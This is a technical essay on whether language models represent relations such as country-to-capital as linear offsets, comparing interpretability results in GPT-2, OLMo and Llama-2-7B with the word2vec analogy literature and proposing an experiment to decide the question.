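Adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state for Poland can produce "Warsaw" only if that state shares a direction with "Warsaw". Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) prove in *Feature Resemblance* that training can align the internal vectors of entities with a common property. For example, if a model learns that chairs and sofas are both used for resting, it maps the two words to similar vectors. When it also learns that a sofa is furniture, it labels a chair as furniture too.

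The proof uses a simplified attention block followed by a linear layer, with all token vectors initially at right angles to each other. The model infers that chairs are furniture if it learns together that chairs are for resting, sofas are for resting, and sofas are furniture. It also does so if it learns the two facts about resting first and the sofa's category afterwards. If it learns that sofas are for resting only after the other two facts, it fits every training fact but does no better than chance on the chair's category.

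The failure is partly built into the proof, because the attention weights stay fixed in the second phase and can't align the two vectors late. To see whether it also occurs in ordinary training, Xu and colleagues trained all the weights of a GPT-2 model on synthetic facts and fine-tuned three pretrained models on facts in ordinary language. The table gives the share of correct inferences:

| Model | All facts together | Category last | Shared property last |
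|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, synthetic facts | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

The training order matters in every model, though far less in the pretrained ones. They may already encode the fact that a chair is furniture, which would let them answer without the inference. Similarity between the vectors also doesn't fully predict accuracy. In Llama, training on all facts together produced slightly higher similarity than training on the category last (0.82 against 0.80), but lower accuracy. In Qwen-3-8B, the differences in similarity were less clear until the researchers measured only the most active 20% of feedforward activations.

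This mechanism could supply the shared direction that Bu and colleagues assume. Poland and Warsaw both appear in text about the złoty, the Vistula and the Polish language, so training might give their vectors a common part. Neither paper tests this step. The two vectors could only partly align, because if they were identical, the model couldn't distinguish Poland from Warsaw. The vectors for Poland and China would also have to differ, because both are countries but they have different capitals.

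Xu and colleagues also show that a model may need to learn a word separately as an answer and as a subject. Their model could learn that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, and still fail to connect Dallas with Austin. It succeeded when the training data included examples that map Texas to itself. In the GPT-2 experiment on synthetic facts, such examples raised accuracy on two-step questions from 0% to 99.7%.

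### How often facts appear in the training text

Small models show what training can produce, but not which relations become linear in a real language model. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared relations in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J with the text that the models learned from. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, they counted how often each fact's subject and answer occurred in the same training sequence, across about two trillion tokens.

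For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a linear map from the subject's state to the model's final state, the kind of map Hernandez and colleagues had fitted in GPT-J. They tested the map by using it to edit a subject's state so that the model should give another subject's answer, such as that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. The relation's causality score is the share of edits that work.

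Across relations, this score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together. The correlation was lower for the frequency of subjects alone (0.66) or answers alone (0.59). Above a certain average number of joint appearances, the mean score exceeded 0.9:

| Model | Average joint appearances per fact |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | About 4,000 |

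Versions of OLMo saved at eight points in training, from 41 billion to two trillion tokens, followed the same pattern. Even early in training, a relation was very likely to have a good linear map if its subjects and objects had appeared together often enough. The number of joint appearances therefore seems to matter more than the stage of training. The larger models needed fewer joint appearances, but three models are too few to establish a trend with size.

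A model can learn to answer queries about some relations accurately without representing those relations linearly. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly in 84% of cases when given five worked examples, but the causality score was only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. The model may store these facts as separate entries, or it may use a rule that one linear map doesn't capture.

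The study can't show that frequency causes linearity, because that would require training models on altered text. Common relations may be easier to represent for some other reason. A linear map can also succeed where a fixed vector fails, as the earlier comparison in GPT-J showed. So even when the thresholds indicate that a relation is likely to become linear, a late feedforward layer may not add the same vector for every subject.

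The transplant in GPT-2 Medium may have failed for some countries because they rarely appeared with their capitals in its training data. The frequency result fits this explanation, but Merullo and colleagues' 2025 study compared whole relations rather than countries within one relation. One could test the explanation directly in OLMo by repeating the transplant at each saved point in training and checking whether it starts to work for a country once that country and its capital have appeared together often enough.

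## Comparison with word2vec analogies

Merullo and colleagues claim only a qualitative similarity to word2vec, although their paper's title mentions it. In both cases, adding the same vector to different starting points can give the right answer for each. A stronger claim would be that the feedforward layer's vector is itself an analogy offset, which points in the same direction as the vector for "Paris" minus the vector for "France". Nobody appears to have tested this directly. Word vector arithmetic also works less neatly than its famous examples suggest.

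### How the analogy test works

Mikolov and colleagues first reported such offsets in 2013, in the word vectors of a recurrent neural network (an older kind of language model), and soon afterwards in word2vec. A question in their test reads "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?" To answer it, one computes

X = v(Greece) − v(Athens) + v(Oslo)

and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine with X. X hardly ever coincides with a word's vector, so the "≈" in an analogy means only that the right word is the nearest one. The search also skips the three words in the question, as *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* mentions in a parenthesis (Mikolov and colleagues' 2013 paper).

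A follow-up, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), considered whether the arithmetic works only because word2vec is a simple, nearly linear model. Vectors from the recurrent network, which is highly nonlinear, also improved on the test with more training data. Ten years before the experiments on GPT-2 Medium, the paper took this as a sign that nonlinear models also tend to learn linear structure.

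### A sum of three similarities

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that the test involves no more than comparing words with one another. If every word vector has length 1, the winning word x is the one that maximises

cos(x, Oslo) − cos(x, Athens) + cos(x, Greece)

This holds because the dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, and every candidate X has the same length. A good answer is therefore close to Oslo and Greece and far from Athens.

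One large term can dominate the sum. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", the method answered "Mosul", another Iraqi city. "Iraq" was 0.023 closer to England than "Mosul" was, but "Mosul" was 0.124 closer to Baghdad, so the offset was too weak to move the answer from cities to countries.

Levy and Goldberg also tried a version that uses only the direction of the offset and ignores how far the answer lies from the starting word. Accuracy on Mikolov's questions fell from 62.7% to 14.5%. They explain that for "man is to woman as king is to what?", this version tends to find a feminine word that isn't necessarily royal. It did better than the usual method (44.8% against 38.5%) on a test where related word pairs are supplied and only need to be ranked.

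So the offset mostly changes the class of the word, and closeness to the starting word determines which member of that class is selected. The feedforward layers of Pythia-2.8B similarly raise the scores of many cities, and other components determine which one is selected. The errors also look similar. With an improved formula, 39% of the errors on word vectors were answers that recurred at least ten times for the same relation. For example, "Slovak" was given as a wrong nationality 39 times, much as GPT-2 Medium gave Vienna as the capital of Armenia.

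### Letting the input words compete

The test results depend heavily on excluding the input words from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, repeated the test on word2vec vectors without excluding them. The nearest word to X was the starting word, such as "Oslo", in 93% of cases and the second word of the example, such as "Greece", in another 5%. The right answer was therefore the nearest word in at most 2% of cases.

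A small made-up example shows how an offset can look successful without doing any work. Suppose we start from "China" and add an offset that favours capitals slightly:

| Word | Similarity to China | Change from the offset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Beijing | 0.7 | +0.1 | 0.8 |
| Japan | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

Adding the country-to-capital offset to the word2vec vector for "China" gives a vector whose nearest word is still "China". If we exclude "China", the nearest word is "Beijing", but it would also have been "Beijing" with no offset at all. Linzen measured how often this happens by taking the starting word's nearest neighbour without adding an offset. This gave the right plural for 70% of nouns. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave the right plural for 45%.

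A consistent offset should also work backwards, because the step from Greece to Athens is the exact reverse of the step from Athens to Greece. For well-known capitals, accuracy was 90% from capital to country but only 53% from country to capital, the direction GPT-2 Medium has to take. Across relations, the change in accuracy after reversal correlated at 0.72 with the change for the method that ignores the offset, so the layout of each word's neighbourhood explains much of the result.

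Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found the same dependence on closeness in two sets of published vectors and for a wider range of relations. They also showed that offsets for one relation can differ considerably. They added the offset from each of ten pairs, such as "tell" and "retell", to "marry". Only the offset from "apply" and "reapply" led to "remarry", while the others led to words such as "fiancée", "eloped" and "marrying".

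Rogers and colleagues infer that a typical offset is too small to move a vector out of the starting word's neighbourhood. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, dispute this. In the word2vec vectors they measured, offsets were about as long as the word vectors. The offsets fail because those from different pairs are not parallel enough. Most of the offset from France to Paris points in directions that don't help to get from China to Beijing, and the part that does help is too short to cover that distance. The result is the same as in the table above, but the explanation matters for transformers, because lengthening a badly aligned vector also lengthens its irrelevant part.

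### Class or correct pair

Fournier and colleagues also distinguished two reasons why offsets might be parallel. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, any step from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction, even from France to London. The offsets capture the relation "capital of" only if they are more parallel for correctly matched pairs than for mismatched ones.

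They compared the offsets of true pairs with offsets after shuffling the second words. Their pairing score is the chance that two true offsets are more similar to each other than two shuffled ones, so 0.5 means that the correct pairing makes no difference. For word2vec, the averages were:

| Type of relation | Similarity of true offsets | Similarity of shuffled offsets | Pairing score |
|---|---|---|---|
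| Inflections, such as plurals | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Facts, such as capitals and animal sounds | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |

For facts, then, most of the parallelism comes from the classes. GPT-2's token vectors had an even lower pairing score, 0.513. That score is an average over ten relations, so capitals could have scored higher, but it gives little reason to expect a clean capital-of offset in GPT-2's vocabulary. If the late layers of GPT-2 Medium use such an offset, the earlier layers probably have to create the structure for it.

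Averaging the offsets over many pairs does not help with the pairing:

average of (capital − country) = average capital − average country

The averaged offset is the same no matter which capital is paired with which country, so it can't contain the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. A fixed vector from a feedforward layer can't contain that fact either.

### Which relations work

Much of the reputation of analogy offsets comes from questions about capital cities. Two of the 14 relations in the original test pair capitals with countries, and they make up 57% of its questions about meaning. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a more balanced test with 40 relations and 50 word pairs for each. GloVe, another method for making static vectors, scored 80.4% on the original test but only 28.5%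 on the new one.

Merullo and colleagues cite this work as another similarity, reading it as showing that static offsets fail for relations that are not one-to-one. They found no rise of the subject in GPT-2 Medium for the same kind of relation. Most of their tasks have a close counterpart in the larger test, which allows a direct comparison. The accuracies below are for vectors that Gladkova and colleagues built from word counts. Roughly the same relations were easy and hard for GloVe vectors.

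| Relation | Accuracy of static offsets | Subject rises first in GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and country | 77% | Yes |
| Plural of a noun | 71% | Mostly no |
| Third person of a verb | 37% | Yes |
| Past tense of a verb | 32% | Yes |
| Official language | 28% | No |
| Opposite with "un-" | 13% | Yes |
| Kind of animal | 10% | No |
| Nationality of a person | 10% | No |

The relations that static vectors solve only loosely match those that show the pattern in GPT-2 Medium. Plurals are among the easiest relations for static vectors but mostly lack the pattern, while opposites with "un-" show it even though static offsets rarely solve them. Being one-to-one isn't enough to make a relation solvable with static vectors either, since adding "-less" to a noun scored 0%. The most reliable transplant, which capitalises words, has no counterpart in this test because the test's vocabulary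 is all lower-case.

The rule about input words also lowers scores on relations where several words share an answer. If the example is "Argentina is to Spanish" and the question is about Mexico, the right answer is "Spanish", which the search skips because it is an input word. Rogers and colleagues list official languages and the colours of things among the relations affected. When Fournier and colleagues allowed the input words, word2vec's average fell from 68.6% to 9.9% on inflections but rose slightly on factual relations, from 19.8% to 20.3%, possibly because some of those relations have shared answers. Some of the failures on many-to-one relations therefore come from the scoring and aren't evidence that the two kinds of vector are alike.

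### Why offsets arise from word counts

Word2vec never sees an analogy during training. It learns only which words occur near which others, and a measure called pointwise mutual information (PMI) summarises this:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(c | w) / p(c) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of "Warsaw" and "embassy" is high if "embassy" is much more common near "Warsaw" than in text generally. Word2vec gives each word one vector as a target and another as a neighbour. If training reaches its optimum, the dot product of a target vector and a neighbour vector equals the PMI of the two words, minus a constant.

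Now suppose that "embassy" is five times as common near "Paris" as near "France", and also five times as common near "Warsaw" as near "Poland". Then

PMI(Paris, embassy) − PMI(France, embassy) = log 5 = PMI(Warsaw, embassy) − PMI(Poland, embassy)

If such ratios match for every neighbouring word, the list of PMI values changes by the same amounts from France to Paris as from Poland to Warsaw. Word vectors are compressed versions of these lists, so their offsets are approximately equal too.

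The ratios never match exactly, and *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) derives the resulting error. In its example, the vector for "king" equals the sum of the vectors for "man" and "royal", apart from two kinds of error. One measures how far the words around "king" differ from the words around "man" and "royal" when these occur together. The other measures how strongly "man" and "royal" depend on each other. The paper extends the argument to subtraction and so to analogies. The proof assumes, without showing it for word2vec itself, that compressing the PMI values roughly preserves sums.

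*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains why the ratios should match. In the paper's model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute independently multiplies the chance that two words occur together. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so any analogy between the attributes also holds exactly between the vectors. On Wikipedia text, vectors built from the logarithms of the ratios solved more analogies than vectors built from the raw ratios.

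Their model also explains an earlier finding that an analogy still holds when one deletes the co-occurrences of its own word pairs, such as "king" with "queen", because the other words in the vocabulary carry enough information about the attributes. Large language models may differ, since relations in OLMo and GPT-J mostly had good linear maps when their subjects and answers often appeared together, though this is only a correlation.

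The argument from ratios resembles the argument from log odds, which suggests why a next-word predictor might learn a constant shift. In both arguments, a regularity in the text makes addition a good fit. But word2vec has few other ways to fit the text, because its scores are plain dot products of word vectors, while a transformer could use a lookup table instead.

### Analogies inside Llama-2-7B

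Feucht and colleagues ran the word2vec analogy test on the internal states of Llama-2-7B. They put each word in a short neutral phrase, such as "She travelled to Athens", and used the model's state at the word's last token as its vector. With these raw states, the nearest neighbour of sums of the form Athens − Greece + China was the right capital in at most 47% of cases.

The researchers suspected that other information in the state, such as a word's spelling, was interfering. To filter it out, they used the weights of concept heads, which are attention heads that copy meanings. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, had identified these heads. Moving these heads' outputs from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one changed the concept the model expressed but not the language.

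Feucht and colleagues added up the fixed matrices of the top 80 concept heads and multiplied every state by the sum, which they call the concept lens. Accuracy on capitals rose to 80%, about the same as Llama-2-7B's when it answers the question after five worked examples. Adding up the matrices of all heads worked less well. The improvement isn't a result of fitting the test, since the matrices come straight from the model and nobody trained them on analogies.

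A second lens, built from attention heads that copy the literal token, suits changes of form. It raised accuracy from about 30% to about 80% on analogies such as "code is to coding as dance is to dancing". Across the 14 original relations, the concept lens did better on most relations of meaning, and the token lens did better on most relations of form. Both lenses worked for noun plurals, but only the token lens worked for verb forms such as "searches". Accuracy was poor on opposites, as one would expect when adding any fixed vector.

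The scoring is stricter than Mikolov's in that the input words remain candidates. They are often the wrong answers chosen, so an offset has to move the state away from "China" to succeed. But the scoring is also easier, because the only candidates are the words in the task. The original set of well-known capitals, for example, has 23 pairs and therefore 46 candidates, instead of a whole vocabulary. Feucht and colleagues report no test with shuffled pairs, so the 80% could combine a general step from countries to capitals with a close match between the filtered states of China and Beijing.

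On their project page, they speculate that the city vector in GPT-2 Medium is the same as Athens − Greece in this filtered space. Their reason is that the feedforward layers in question come after the concept heads have done their copying, so these layers could have learned to use what the heads write. This is plausible because the lens gives vectors in the coordinates of the residual stream, which every later layer can read. But many other accounts also fit this timing, and the two results come from different models.

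### The two kinds of vector side by side

| | Word2vec offset | Offset in Llama-2-7B | Feedforward vector in GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Difference between two fixed word vectors | Difference between two words' states, after the concept lens | Output of one layer during a question about Poland |
| Starting point | A third word's fixed vector | A third word's state, after the same lens | The state at the final position, which reads as the country |
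| Who adds it | The experimenter | The experimenter | The model, in the original question |
| Competing words | The vocabulary without the input words | The words of the task, with the input words | The whole vocabulary, with the country |
| Right capital in first place | 53%, for well-known countries | 80% | 21.3%, after a transplant |

The percentages come from tests of very different difficulty. In the transplant, the model has to rank "Beijing" above "China", and in most failures it still ranked the country first. Mikolov's rule would exclude the country from the possible answers and so count some of these failures as successes. It would also raise the score of the unmodified model, which already ranked the right capital about tenth. Measuring the vector's contribution would therefore require Linzen's comparison with no vector.

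However, the transplant has its own advantage, because it used six copies of the city vector, while the analogy test adds an offset once. A single copy behaved much like a word2vec offset that moves the result towards Beijing but leaves it closest to China.

The best-supported similarity is that in both cases, a vector taken from one example helps with other subjects, but whatever it is added to must supply the link between the subject and its answer. The experiments on GPT-2 Medium go further than the word2vec tests in one respect, because the model produced the vector itself while answering a question, whereas word2vec doesn't add offsets during training or use.

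The two vectors point the same way, but so far this is only a resemblance. A fixed shift towards capitals is simple enough that two systems could arrive at it by different routes and with different vectors. Minegishi and colleagues did compare a learned relation with an offset and found that they aligned, but their model was a tiny transformer trained on made-up facts.

### An experiment that would decide

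A direct test needs both vectors from the same model, for instance Llama-2-7B:

1. Ask for the capitals of many countries and average the feedforward outputs at the final position, in the layers where the capital overtakes the country. Subtract the average for questions about the same countries' currencies and languages. Call the result r.
2. Put the names of the countries and capitals in neutral phrases and average the offsets between them at the same layers, with and without the concept lens. Call the result d.
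3. Measure the cosine between r and d, and compare it with the cosine between r and the offsets for other relations, such as country and currency.
4. Rescale d to the length of r and add it to the random-word prompts in place of the city vector. Record the right capital's rank among all tokens and among capitals, and repeat the run with no vector and with an offset for another relation.
5. Ask the ordinary questions about capitals again, but remove from each feedforward output only the part that points along d.

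A high cosine and a successful transplant would show that the analogy offset can replace the feedforward layers' outputs. The last step tests whether the layers normally add this offset, by removing the part of their outputs along d. If this hurts the answers nearly as much as deleting the outputs altogether, and removing parts of the same size along other directions does not, the layers are adding an analogy offset. If the model still answers correctly, its states allow word2vec-style arithmetic, but it finds capitals in some other way.
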